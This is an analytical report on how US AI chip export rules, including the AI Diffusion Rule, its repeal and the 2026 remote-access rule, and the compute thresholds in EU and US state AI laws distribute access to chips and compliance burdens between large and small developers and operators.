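### One approved company and four rivals

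Suppose five companies in a middle-group country want AI chips and one of them wins national status. The other four split the country's quota equally, so each gets about 12,500 H100s. By 2027 the approved company could own about 320,000, which is 86.5% of the total and 25.6 times as many as any rival.

The gap would have widened because the approved company's allowance grew eightfold while the country's quota stayed fixed. The table's figures are based on the assumption that the four rivals fill the quota at once.

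| Period | Approved company's allowance (H100s) | Its share of the five companies' total | Multiple of each rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | 40,000 | 44.5% | 3.2 |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 100,000 | 66.7% | 8.0 |
| Fourth quarter of 2026 | 270,000 | 84.4% | 21.6 |
| 2027 | 320,000 | 86.5% | 25.6 |

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) is about 7,500 with the 2027 figures. It would be 2,000 if all five companies had the same number of chips.

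The calculation leaves out small orders. If each rival also bought 1,700 H100s a year for three years, it would have about 17,600 and the ratio would fall to 18. The calculation also assumes that the rivals share equally, which the rule did not require, and an unequal split would widen the gap for those with smaller shares. If one rival took 40,000 and the other three split the rest equally, the approved company could own 97 times as much as each of those three, not counting small orders.

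These numbers are also upper limits. Few companies in the middle group could afford 320,000 H100s, which would cost roughly $10 billion to $13 billion at $30,000 to $40,000 a chip. An approved company that could afford only 30,000 would own 2.4 times as many as each rival.

The approval also left more of the quota for the company's four rivals. Split five ways, the quota would have given each company about 10,000 H100s, but split four ways it gave each rival about 12,500. If all five had qualified, each could have bought up to 320,000, and the quota would not have limited any of them.

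### Which part of the rule caused which gap

Changing one part of the rule at a time helps show what caused the 86.5%. If the United States had moved the country to the top group, the quota would have disappeared and each of the five companies could have bought whatever it could afford. The richest might still have owned 25 times as much as the poorest, but that gap would reflect wealth they had before the rule. The scarcity comes from the country's place in the middle group, which the US government chose openly, so this part of the rule was a status rule.

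If the country had instead stayed in the middle group and no company had been able to win approval, all five would have competed for 49,900 H100s on the same terms, and the first to sign a large contract could have taken most of them. This is the rule's clearest case of a uniform condition producing unequal access. The effect is limited, though, because no company could have gained more than the full quota.

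The largest gap in access comes from approval. Every company in the country could apply, and the written security conditions were largely the same for all. But the fixed costs would have kept out the smallest companies. The bureau also judged matters such as an applicant's ownership and financial health, and the two governments had to agree. It could therefore be hard to tell whether cost or official judgement had stopped a small company from qualifying.

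Medium-sized buyers would probably have been in the worst position. A company that needed 5,000 H100s in one year would have been far above the small-order limit, but might have found it uneconomic to build a guarded and certified data centre for so few chips. It would have had to rely on the shared quota.

### How far the small-order exception protected universities

The bureau defended the rule by saying that it affected only buyers near the frontier of AI development. This is largely convincing for organisations that own their chips. An allowance of 1,700 H100s costs $50 million to $70 million a year, far more than most university departments or young companies could spend. It was also more generous than the China rules, which required a licence to export even one restricted chip. Buyers within the allowance would not have had to compete with a telecoms company for the quota or build windowless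 server rooms.

The bar on distributors weakens this defence. A large company can buy directly from a server manufacturer abroad, but a university that wants 16 chips may depend on a local reseller. That purchase would have needed a licence and counted against the quota, unless the university found an exporter willing to fill a small direct order.

A more serious problem is that many small organisations rent computing power from cloud companies, whose limit did not rise with the number of customers they served. A local cloud company serving a hundred start-ups had the same limit of 1,700 H100s a year as a single start-up buying its own chips. Without approval, the cloud company would have had to seek more chips from the quota, and its customers would have shared any shortage. They might then have turned to an approved competitor, which could have raised its prices if it had no other rival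 of similar size.

Companies in capped countries could have got around the caps by renting chips in the top group, which the rule allowed for running models and for most training. Owners in the top group needed permission to rent out chips to outsiders for training the most advanced closed models, those that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A Polish start-up could therefore have rented from a German data centre for almost any ordinary purpose. The rule would have made ownership of chips more unequal than their use, though renters would still have depended on foreign suppliers and their prices.

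### Objections from companies and governments

Nvidia and AMD argued that the limits would push some countries to buy AI technology from China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a Senate hearing that the rule had signalled to 120 nations that they could not necessarily count on American supply. The European Commission objected that the rule reduced dozens of countries to second-tier status, and wanted every EU member to be able to buy without limits. Mondaq's *Throwing Away The Toaster*, a commentary by an American lawyer, adds that the top group left out Iceland and Israel, although both are friendly to the United States.

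The chip makers had an obvious commercial interest, since a quota on their customers is a quota on their sales. Microsoft's position is more interesting, because a company of its size was well placed to win universal status and might have gained on smaller cloud companies abroad. Its opposition suggests that it valued an open market, or its customers' trust, more than that advantage. (It may also simply have disliked the limits on where it could build.)

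These objections concern the ranking of countries and the burden on the industry, not small buyers in middle-group countries, who would have had to compete with larger ones for the quota. Swanson (2025) reports in *BIS Reverses Course On AI Diffusion Rule* that the bureau gave similar reasons for withdrawing the rule, citing unnecessary burdens on industry, tension with second-tier partners and harm to American innovation. The bureau received 67 public comments on the rule (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025), and some of those may have raised the position of small buyers.

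### From announcement to repeal

The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies did not have to comply with most of it until 15 May. That week Jeffrey Kessler told his staff not to enforce it while they prepared its formal repeal, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. The older controls on China and most of the Middle East remained in force.

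The text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. In August 2026, CustomsMobile, a website that reprints US trade regulations, still showed instructions for exporters to countries with a quota. The repeal is part of the bureau's new rule on remote access to chips, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). In the new rule, the bureau says the old one had "never been enforced", as The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports. The repeal is scheduled to take effect on 19 November, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

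The scheme's licence exceptions may have had a real effect, because the bureau made them available as soon as it published the rule so that companies could use them before the compliance date. *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C75*, a notice to exporters, gave the small-order exception its own code for export filings. Small buyers in countries where the older controls already required licences, including most of the Middle East, could in principle have used this exception at once, but it is unclear how many did.

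Companies may also have changed their plans because they expected the rule to apply. *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (January 2025), by the law firm Gibson Dunn, advised the firm's clients to review their plans for training and deploying AI models and to prepare for licence applications. This advice does not show that any company moved a data centre or brought forward an order.

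Buyers in countries with quotas had a reason to hurry. Poland, for example, had needed no licence before the rule, so Polish buyers could keep importing freely until 15 May. Because the bureau counted licensed chips, those imports would probably not have reduced Poland's quota. Companies with cash could have used those four months to build up stock, as Chinese buyers could with the A800. Demand for AI chips was growing almost everywhere, so evidence of such a rush would have to show Polish orders rising more than orders in a country like Germany, where buyers had no quota to avoid.

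## The November 2026 US rule on remote access to chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, repealed the AI Diffusion Rule and limits Chinese companies' renting of advanced chips worldwide. These companies already needed a licence to buy such chips abroad, as CM Trade Law's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026) explained in June, but they usually didn't need one to rent them. The new rule also requires a licence for chips sent to five countries, unless the buyer is American. It is an interim final rule, so it already applies, but its details may still change because the public can comment until 19 January 2027.

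### How much a data centre may rent to Chinese companies

A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre that gives companies from restricted countries access to a total processing performance (TPP) of more than 12 million. The restricted countries are Macau and 24 countries under US arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The rule also covers companies based elsewhere if their ultimate parent is in a restricted country, such as a Singapore subsidiary of ByteDance.

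An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so a data centre can rent out up to 757 of them to a restricted company without exceeding the limit. The limit counts only the capacity that restricted companies use, so a German operator with 100,000 H100s and no restricted customers needs no licence. WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low, because the Diffusion Rule let a buyer receive more than twice as much in a small order. That comparison is a little unfair, since the small-order limit counted every chip a buyer received, whoever used it. But the new limit will allow fewer chips as they get faster. For example, it allows only about 330 of Google's TPUv7s.

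The bureau also claims that an older control already requires a licence when a restricted company is a data centre's main remote user, with more than 50% of its total computing power. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes the passage. Together, the two tests affect operators of different sizes very differently:

| Size of data centre (H100s) | Most that one Chinese company can rent without a licence | Share of capacity |
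|---|---|---|
| 500 | 250 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 50% |
| 2,000 | 757 | 38% |
| 100,000 | 757 | 0.8% |

If a Chinese games company wants to rent 600 H100s, an operator with 1,000 needs a licence because the customer would use 60% of its capacity, but an operator with 100,000 does not. The percentage test therefore helps the large operator win this customer, even though it is the same for everyone. The fixed limit of 12 million TPP favours small operators, because it restricts large operators to a much smaller share of their capacity, while a data centre with 700 H100s can never exceed it.

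Sites count as one if they are linked, meaning that they share resources and balance workloads as a single whole. An operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting a customer's chips between two linked sites. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) suggests that companies with several sites consider separating the capacity that serves restricted customers from the rest. Independent sites each seem to have their own limit of 757 H100s. Only a company with more than one site can use these separate limits, and its customer could not use all the chips for a single training run.

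It is less clear whether unrelated Chinese customers share one limit. Katten describes the limit as applying to a company and recommends tracking it for each customer group, whereas Morrison Foerster refers to companies in the plural. For an operator with twenty small Chinese customers, the answer determines whether it needs a licence.

The rule exempts computing used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose which products or videos to show, if the supplier files details with the bureau. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) says this may benefit some social media and online retail companies. The exemption does not help a Chinese start-up that trains a language model, because systems that generate text or images do not qualify. Katten warns that another passage of the rule appears to require even recommender operators to get a licence after 90 days.

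### Suppliers and cloud companies as enforcers

Before shipping chips to a foreign data centre, a supplier must find out how the data centre checks its customers, including whether anyone in a restricted country owns or controls them. The supplier must also keep records of this, according to National Law Review. If the data centre refuses to provide enough information or cannot do so, the bureau presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use. The supplier must then resolve the doubt before shipping.

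The checks extend beyond direct customers. According to Holland & Knight, the bureau also counts capacity used by a company outside the restricted countries if that company trains models for a Chinese company or provides models to one. A Malaysian start-up that rents 1,000 H100s and supplies a model to a Chinese retailer could therefore create a problem for a chip supplier it has never dealt with.

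The presumption applies equally to operators that hide their customers and operators that do not know them. Colocation operators provide the building and power while tenants install their own servers, so the operators may know little about who uses the computing power. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, makes this point in The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026), and adds that confidentiality agreements bind most Malaysian operators. A company that runs its own cloud service has a contract with each customer and can usually answer more of a supplier's questions.

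Earlier proposals gave cloud companies this kind of role. Heim and colleagues discussed customer identification as a way for governments to track who uses large amounts of compute. The January 2026 rule on H200 sales required buyers in China to vet their remote users, as Morgan Lewis' *BIS revises export review policy for advanced AI chips destined for China* (2026) describes. Representative Michael Lawler proposed a bill to extend export controls to remote access. The House passed it, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), but it has not become law.

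All of these make private companies responsible for enforcing a public rule, much as banks check for money laundering. Large providers pay less per customer for compliance, and they may also learn about competitors. A small cloud company that resells capacity rented from a large one may have to disclose its customers to that provider, which would like to serve them directly.

Nvidia also acts as an enforcer. Earlier in November, it told data centre operators that 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*. Suppliers have good reason to prefer buyers that are easy to check, because chips are scarce and suppliers bear the legal risk.

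### The 90-day deadline for existing customers

A data centre that already served restricted companies above the limit must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or face "future export restrictions". The rule covers chips that are already installed, which the 2022 rule on China largely did not. If an operator takes on a large Chinese customer, the bureau will treat the change of use as a transfer that needs a licence, even if the operator had no part in importing the chips.

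Operators must have the licence by the deadline, and Legal 500 notes that the consequences for an operator that applies but doesn't receive one in time remain unclear. An operator that earns 40% of its income from one Chinese tenant might have to choose in February between losing the tenant and risking its future supply of chips. An operator that earns 1% of its income from such a tenant can afford to suspend the service while it waits for the licence.

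Lawyers also question whether the bureau has the authority to impose all of this. According to WilmerHale, the bureau had previously advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside the export rules, and had supported changing the law to cover remote access. Morrison Foerster calls the bureau's claims about earlier rental arrangements contestable. The bureau nonetheless advises companies to report themselves if they broke the older control as the bureau now interprets it.

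The Bureau of Industry and Security said in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the rule was written by, and at the direction of, the Treasury and the National Security Council. Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations had never seen that happen. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that the agencies disagreed about issuing the rule.

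### Exemptions by headquarters and by name

The limit on renting and the customer checks apply equally to all operators, and WilmerHale points out that they contain no exception for data centres run by American companies. They do single out customers from restricted countries. Other parts of the rule set conditions that depend on who the buyer or chip designer is.

Chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or transferred within them, now need a licence whatever their use. The bureau says these countries present a higher-than-normal risk that chips will be diverted to prohibited users. This requirement does not apply if the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States and the supplier files monthly reports. The reports list the parties and their parents, the destination, any further end users, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date.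 The first reports were due on 1 December 2026, according to Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026).

This exemption is narrower than the privileges of the Diffusion Rule's top group, which also included partners such as Japan. A Japanese cloud company that wants to build in Malaysia now needs a licence, while a newly founded American one does not. Small buyers also have no general exemption, because the repeal removed the allowance of about 1,700 H100s a year. A Malaysian university that wants 16 chips did not need a licence before 19 November, but now it does unless one of the remaining exceptions applies.

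A security argument for treating American companies differently is that US authorities can investigate them more easily than companies based abroad, and can see from the monthly reports where their chips went. But the location of a company's headquarters is a poor indicator of who uses its chips, since an American company can rent to Chinese customers up to the same limit as a Malaysian one. The exemption does not depend on a company's size, but it clearly helps the five hyperscalers, which are all American.

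The United Arab Emirates has a more favourable arrangement than the five countries. Most shipments there need a licence, but the bureau presumes that it will approve them. Applicants in the five countries get no such presumption. Companies on an official list can receive chips in the Emirates without a licence if all the end users are also on the list. According to Legal 500, these companies must still respect the limit on renting.

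The rule also affects who can design chips. A chip factory needs a licence to hand over certain advanced chips if their designer has neither "approved" nor "authorised" status. Only designers headquartered in Taiwan or two groups of partner countries can be authorised. An Israeli designer without approval therefore faces immediate disruption, according to Holland & Knight. In an April notice, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) gave designers until 31 December to apply for approval, after which applicants may count as authorised for 180 days. Delays for new designers could leave buyers more dependent on established ones, though the effect on who owns chips would take years to appear.

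### Two orders for 2,000 chips in Malaysia

Suppose a large American cloud company and a small Malaysian operator each order 2,000 H100s for a data centre in Johor, Malaysia. Each order has a TPP of 31.7 million and costs $60 million to $80 million, at $30,000 to $40,000 a chip.

| | American cloud company | Malaysian operator |
|---|---|---|
| Licence to receive the chips | None; the supplier reports monthly | Needed; the bureau decides case by case |
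| Customer checks and records | Must satisfy the supplier | Must satisfy the supplier |
| Waiting time | Delivery | Licence review and delivery |
| Renting to one Chinese company | Up to 757 H100s across linked sites | Up to 757 H100s across linked sites |
| Main risk to a lender | Small part of a large business | Delivery, income and resale value may depend on licences |

When the bureau decides on the Malaysian order, it considers how the order would affect US national security and foreign policy, how effective Malaysia's export controls are, and how well Malaysia cooperates on enforcement. The operator can improve its own customer checks, but it has little influence over its government's record on export controls and enforcement.

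Neither Dechert nor Katten estimates the cost of complying, so any estimate has to rely on assumed figures. If the operator spent $500,000 on lawyers, customer checks and records, compliance would cost $250 a chip, less than 1% of the purchase price.

Waiting could cost the Malaysian operator much more. If it had already borrowed $70 million at 10% interest and the licence took six months, it would pay $3.5 million in interest, or $1,750 a chip, before earning any rent. If the lender released the money only on delivery, the operator would avoid most of that interest but still have to pay for an empty building.

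Dechert warn lenders that licensing can affect a project's delivery schedule, its income and the value of its collateral. The chips may be the security for the loan. If the operator failed to repay, the lender might want to sell them within Malaysia, where a buyer would need a licence unless it was American or had an American parent. A lender that expects a difficult sale is likely to charge more interest or lend less. A hyperscaler can pay for a $70 million order from its ordinary budget, so it may not need a loan.

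The Malaysian operator could also lose its main customer because of the limit on renting. If it had planned to rent all 2,000 chips to one Chinese company, it would have to find other customers for 1,243 of them or seek permission for the whole contract. The American company would face the same limit but could use the spare chips itself. Malaysia's second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, said that Western companies dominate the country's hyperscale sector and mostly use their capacity themselves, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*.

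If both companies placed these orders for a site in Germany, neither would need a licence just to import the chips. They would face the same customer checks and the same limit on renting. The US government's choice of five countries and its exemption for American buyers therefore cause the extra licence, the wait and the difficulty of reselling chips in Johor. The uniform part of the rule would still put the small operator at a disadvantage in Germany, because compliance costs are fixed and the operator depends on fewer customers.

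The Malaysian operator could instead lease its building to an American company that brings its own chips. The operator would keep some of the income without importing any chips, but local start-ups in that building would have to rent chips from the American tenant.

### Reactions in the first two weeks

Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told data centres to comply and said the rule would give investors clear direction, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*. He was unsure how it would affect individual companies' financing, and he expected more extensive customer checks for companies dealing with customers from outside the United States. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that his ministry planned to notify all 117 approved data centre projects once it had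 official details from Washington.

Amir played down the effect and expected demand for computing power to remain strong. *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that investors and lenders were reassessing the risks in Johor, after Malaysia attracted RM123.5 billion of investment in data centres and cloud computing in the first nine months of 2026.

The Malaysian bank CIMB gave one of the few estimates of the rule's economic cost. In its worst case, a six-month disruption to data centres and the postponement of a quarter of the capacity under construction would lower Malaysia's economic growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points. The estimate covers the whole economy, so it does not separate the effect on small Malaysian operators from the effect on American operators, which may be able to carry on building.

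Supporters of the rule focus on China's access. Lawler argued in Congress that controls on physical exports still let China use American technology through the cloud. The bureau also said it wanted to stop companies from circumventing existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company, provides some support for this argument. Megaspeed supplied computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in South-East Asia, and US authorities are investigating whether it also diverted chips to China, which it denies. However, the case does not justify requiring a licence for a Japanese buyer in Malaysia but not for an American one.

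### Measuring a change in market shares

The monthly reports should tell the bureau how many chips each exempt American buyer in the five countries receives. For other buyers, it has licensing records. If it published both sets of data by size of buyer, along with refusals and waiting times, researchers could see whether small local companies were getting fewer chips and whether licensing was the obstacle. They would still need to know who owned which chips before 19 November, because existing owners kept their chips and only new purchases or transfers need the new import licence.

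Malaysia may eventually provide some of this information. It plans to make data centres disclose their electricity consumption and the number of controlled chips they import. But the ministry does not yet have details of operators' customers in China, and the government does not expect to put its data centre bill to parliament until 2027.

A fall in the Malaysian-owned share of chips would by itself be weak evidence of the rule's effect, since American hyperscalers were already expanding before it. The evidence would be stronger if the locally owned share held steady over the same period in a European country where American companies were building just as fast. Rental prices in Johor would help show whom the rule hurt. If local operators lost share but customers paid no more for computing power, the rule would have hurt small owners more than the start-ups that rent from them.

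## Training-compute thresholds in European and US state law

The American export rules limit who can obtain chips. Laws in the European Union and three US states instead place duties on developers whose training compute exceeds a threshold. These duties apply regardless of who owns the hardware, so they cover OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent most of their chips.

None of these laws stops a developer from buying or renting computing power. They can still affect who uses it, because a developer can avoid the duties by training a smaller model.

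### Two American attempts that did not last

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report to the federal government if they trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. It also required reports from owners of any cluster that could perform 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second, about the rated speed of 50,000 H100s. The order gave biological weapons and cyberattacks as its reasons, but as *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) points out, the size of the calculation triggered the duty to report. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

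California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have covered models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and cost more than $100 million to train, and it would have required yearly independent audits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because he thought a small specialised model could be as dangerous as a large one. Later state laws kept the 10<sup>26</sup> figure.

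### Europe's line is ten times lower

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The developer can argue that its model doesn't pose systemic risk, and the Commission can decide that a model below the threshold does.

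The Act has no revenue test for these duties, so a start-up with one large model owes the same as Google. Its fines can also weigh more on small companies. As adopted in 2024, the Act caps fines for developers of general-purpose models at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 million, the cap is 30% of turnover. (The Commission has to set fines in proportion to the offence, so few small companies are likely to come near that.)

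### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state opened its registration portal on 10 November, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 passed the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), and also takes effect on 1 January 2027.

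AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* set the same two thresholds in almost identical definitions. A frontier developer is one that trains a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A large frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting companies under common control.

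| Duty | Frontier developer with revenue up to $500 million | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Basic public report with each new model | Yes | Yes |
| Reports of critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes |
| Public framework for managing catastrophic risk, with a yearly review | No | Yes |
| Summaries of risk assessments with each new model | No | Yes |
| Regular summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months | No | Yes |
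| Registration and a share of the regulator's costs | No | New York and Illinois |
| Yearly independent audit | No | Illinois, from 2028 |

A catastrophic risk here means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Developers must report critical incidents within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in the other two states.

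The duties in the middle column are light. The basic report covers seven items, such as the release date, the languages the model supports and its intended uses. A developer that already publishes these in the model's technical document need not write anything more. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) contrasts this public report with the European system, in which developers make similar disclosures to regulators.

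In New York and Illinois, the civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. New York originally set these maximums at $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

The Illinois audit is probably the most expensive duty. The auditor must have experience with experts in frontier-model safety, and neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the duty begins in January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. A company that first passes $500 million in 2028 would therefore need its first audit in 2029. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that California and New York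 require no audits.

The main tests in these threshold rules do not favour any named class of developer. New York's law has one exemption based on who the developer is, which covers academic research at accredited colleges in New York State and the state's own Empire AI consortium. It does not cover a Massachusetts university that runs a model in New York. The exemption matters little for now because few universities anywhere could pay for 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

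### The step in cost at a threshold

A developer that grows past a threshold takes on the whole cost of the duties at once. If that cost is the same for every developer, it takes a larger share of a smaller developer's AI spending. For example, duties that cost $10 million a year would equal 20% of annual AI spending for a developer that spends $50 million, 2% for one that spends $500 million, and 0.1% for one that spends $10 billion.

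A developer below the threshold will cross it only if it expects to gain more than F from the larger model. If F is $10 million, a challenger that expects to gain $8 million would lose $2 million by crossing, so it stays below. An incumbent that expects to gain $200 million crosses and keeps $190 million. The incumbent expects to gain more because it can sell a better model to more customers.

The incumbent also pays most of the compliance cost F only once a year, however many models it trains. Once it has a framework, safety staff and an auditor, its next large model needs only a new report and new tests. The challenger has to weigh the full cost against the gain from its first large model.

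The California legislature found that the major developers were voluntarily publishing safety frameworks before SB 53, so they also had the advantage of already doing much of what the law required. A smaller competitor can copy the wording of these public frameworks, but it still has to do the testing they describe.

The state laws make this step much smaller because most duties depend on revenue as well as compute. A start-up with $50 million in revenue that crosses 10<sup>26</sup> has to file only the basic report and any incident reports. The challenger in the example would face the $10 million only if it earned more than $500 million a year. In Europe, it would face the full set of duties at 10<sup>25</sup>, regardless of revenue.

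This difference suggests a way to test whether the duties lead developers to hold back. If they do, models should bunch just below 10<sup>26</sup>, as small firms bunch below a tax threshold. But a laboratory might also stop at 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> because it ran out of money, and developers often keep their training totals secret. Bunching would be much better evidence if it appeared only among developers with revenue above $500 million, since those with less revenue face the same technical limits but have little to avoid.

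### How a revenue test changes who is covered

New York originally defined a large developer as one that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on compute for such models, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. A model counted as a frontier model only if it used 10<sup>26</sup> operations and its compute cost more than $100 million (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, 2026). The 2026 amendment replaced the spending test for developers with California's revenue test and dropped the cost condition for models.

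The hypothetical developers below show how much the choice matters. Their training costs are based on an estimate of $88 million for 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which the next part explains.

| Developer | Largest training run | EU systemic-risk duties | Original RAISE duties | Full duties under current state laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up with $2 billion from investors and $50 million in revenue | 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> ($264 million) | Yes | Yes | No |
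| AI company owned by a retailer with $10 billion in sales | 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> ($176 million) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Software company with $2 billion in revenue | 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> ($26 million) | Yes | No | No |
| University laboratory | 10<sup>24</sup> ($0.9 million) | No | No | No |

Well-funded start-ups benefit most from the revenue test. Investors' capital is not revenue, so the state laws treat these companies as small while they have few sales. This helps challengers when they need large training runs but have few customers. It also exempts some very well-funded developers from the framework and audit requirements, which is hard to reconcile with the aim of covering whoever builds the most dangerous models.

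By contrast, the AI company in the second row may have no sales of its own, but it counts as large because of its owner's sales. A start-up that sells a controlling stake to such an owner would therefore take on the full duties.

A revenue threshold gives developers less reason to stay below it than a compute threshold does. Suppose the duties cost $10 million and a developer keeps half of each additional dollar of sales as profit. Giving up $20 million of sales would cost the developer as much as the duties, so staying under the $500 million threshold could save it money only if its revenue would otherwise fall between $500 million and $520 million. A company that triples its revenue every year passes through that range in about two weeks. Staying under a compute threshold by stopping a training run at 9.9 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations is also much easier than turning customers away.

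For start-ups that adapt other companies' models, the operations counted toward the threshold include both the original training and any later fine-tuning. In California and New York, though, a frontier developer is someone who has personally used, or intends to use, the threshold amount of computing power. This appears to leave out a small company that fine-tunes someone else's open model. The Illinois definition is worded slightly differently and is less clear on this point.

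### More models above a fixed line

By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above the European threshold. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceeded 10<sup>26</sup> when Illinois passed its law. It cites a projection by unnamed analysts that about 30 will do so by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. These are counts of models, and the number of companies will grow more slowly. For example, ten developers that each released five such models a year would reach 200 in four years with no new entrants.

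The line also gets cheaper to reach. If an H100 runs at 40% of its rated speed, 10<sup>26</sup> operations take about 35 million chip-hours. At an assumed rent of $2.50 an hour, that is $88 million. (A developer that trained with 16-bit arithmetic throughout would pay about twice as much.)

If the price of an operation halves every two years, a training run at the compute threshold will cost $22 million in 2030. A $10 million compliance cost would then rise from 11% of the price of the run to 45%, even if the law did not change. The developers newly reaching the threshold would also be smaller.

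In the three states, the revenue test would exempt most of these newcomers from the costly duties. But if the revenue threshold also stays at $500 million while the industry grows, more developers will pass that too. California's Department of Technology must review both definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. Among other things, it must consider whether developers can tell before training whether the law will cover them. It can only make recommendations, so the legislature would still have to act. In Europe, the Commission can itself amend the compute threshold.

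### What the duties cost next to the price of training

The cost of meeting the state duties depends mainly on how many people a developer needs for them. Suppose the smallest company that qualifies as large, with $500 million in revenue, hires ten specialists at $400,000 each and pays $2 million for the Illinois audit. It would spend $6 million, or 1.2% of its revenue. A company with $20 billion in revenue that needed three times as many specialists and a $4 million audit would spend $16 million, or 0.08%. The smaller company would spend fifteen times as large a share of its revenue, but a cost of 1.2% is unlikely to decide whether it trains a frontier model.

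The three states require nearly the same contents in a framework, so a developer can use one for all of them, and the second and third laws add much less to compliance costs than the first. Paying the penalties instead of complying would not clearly be cheaper. If a court counted four missing documents as separate violations, a developer could owe $10 million in New York alone.

New York and Illinois both charge large frontier developers a "pro rata" share of the regulator's costs, but neither text specifies what the shares are proportional to, so the burden could fall unevenly. Suppose New York's new AI office costs $5 million a year and there are eight large developers with a combined revenue of $500 billion. Equal shares would be $625,000 each. If the shares followed revenue, a developer with $500 million in revenue would pay $5,000. Regulators could therefore make the charge regressive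 or proportionate without a change in the law.

Audits may cost small developers more than the illustration assumes if auditors are scarce. An earlier draft of California's SB 53 delayed audits until 2030 to let a young auditing industry grow, according to a State Assembly committee analysis. The final law left out the audit requirement, and Illinois will require audits in 2028, two years earlier than California had planned. If only a few firms are qualified by then, they will probably charge high prices and may serve their largest clients first.

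The European line is low enough for the comparison to look quite different:

| Threshold | Rough price of a training run at the line | Duties of $1 million | Duties of $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, 10<sup>25</sup> operations | $9 million | 11% | 114% |
| US states, 10<sup>26</sup> operations | $88 million | 1.1% | 11% |

At the European threshold, compliance costs of $10 million would exceed the cost of the training run. Comparing compliance costs with the training run alone overstates the burden, because a developer also pays for experiments, failed runs and salaries, and complying with the European rules may cost a small developer with a simple product much less than $10 million. But the difference between $1 million and $10 million matters to a company with $30 million to spend on a model, while it is trivial for Google.

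### Gupta and Reddie's argument about capital

Gupta and Reddie, researchers at Berkeley, argue that compute thresholds look neutral but ration access by capital. Regulators want to prevent dangerous uses of AI, which are hard to measure, so they measure compute instead. Because large amounts of compute require large amounts of money, a threshold sorts developers and countries by their wealth and their place in supply chains rather than by the danger they pose.

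They argue that the cost of complying depends on how well an organisation is staffed. Large firms can handle reporting, secure facilities and outside evaluators, while small laboratories and public-interest researchers often cannot. Firms that control the infrastructure also gain influence over which risks regulators take seriously, because they supply the evidence. Dangerous systems can also fall below the thresholds. The Ukrainian military, for example, uses small models on hardware roughly 14 times less powerful than an H200.

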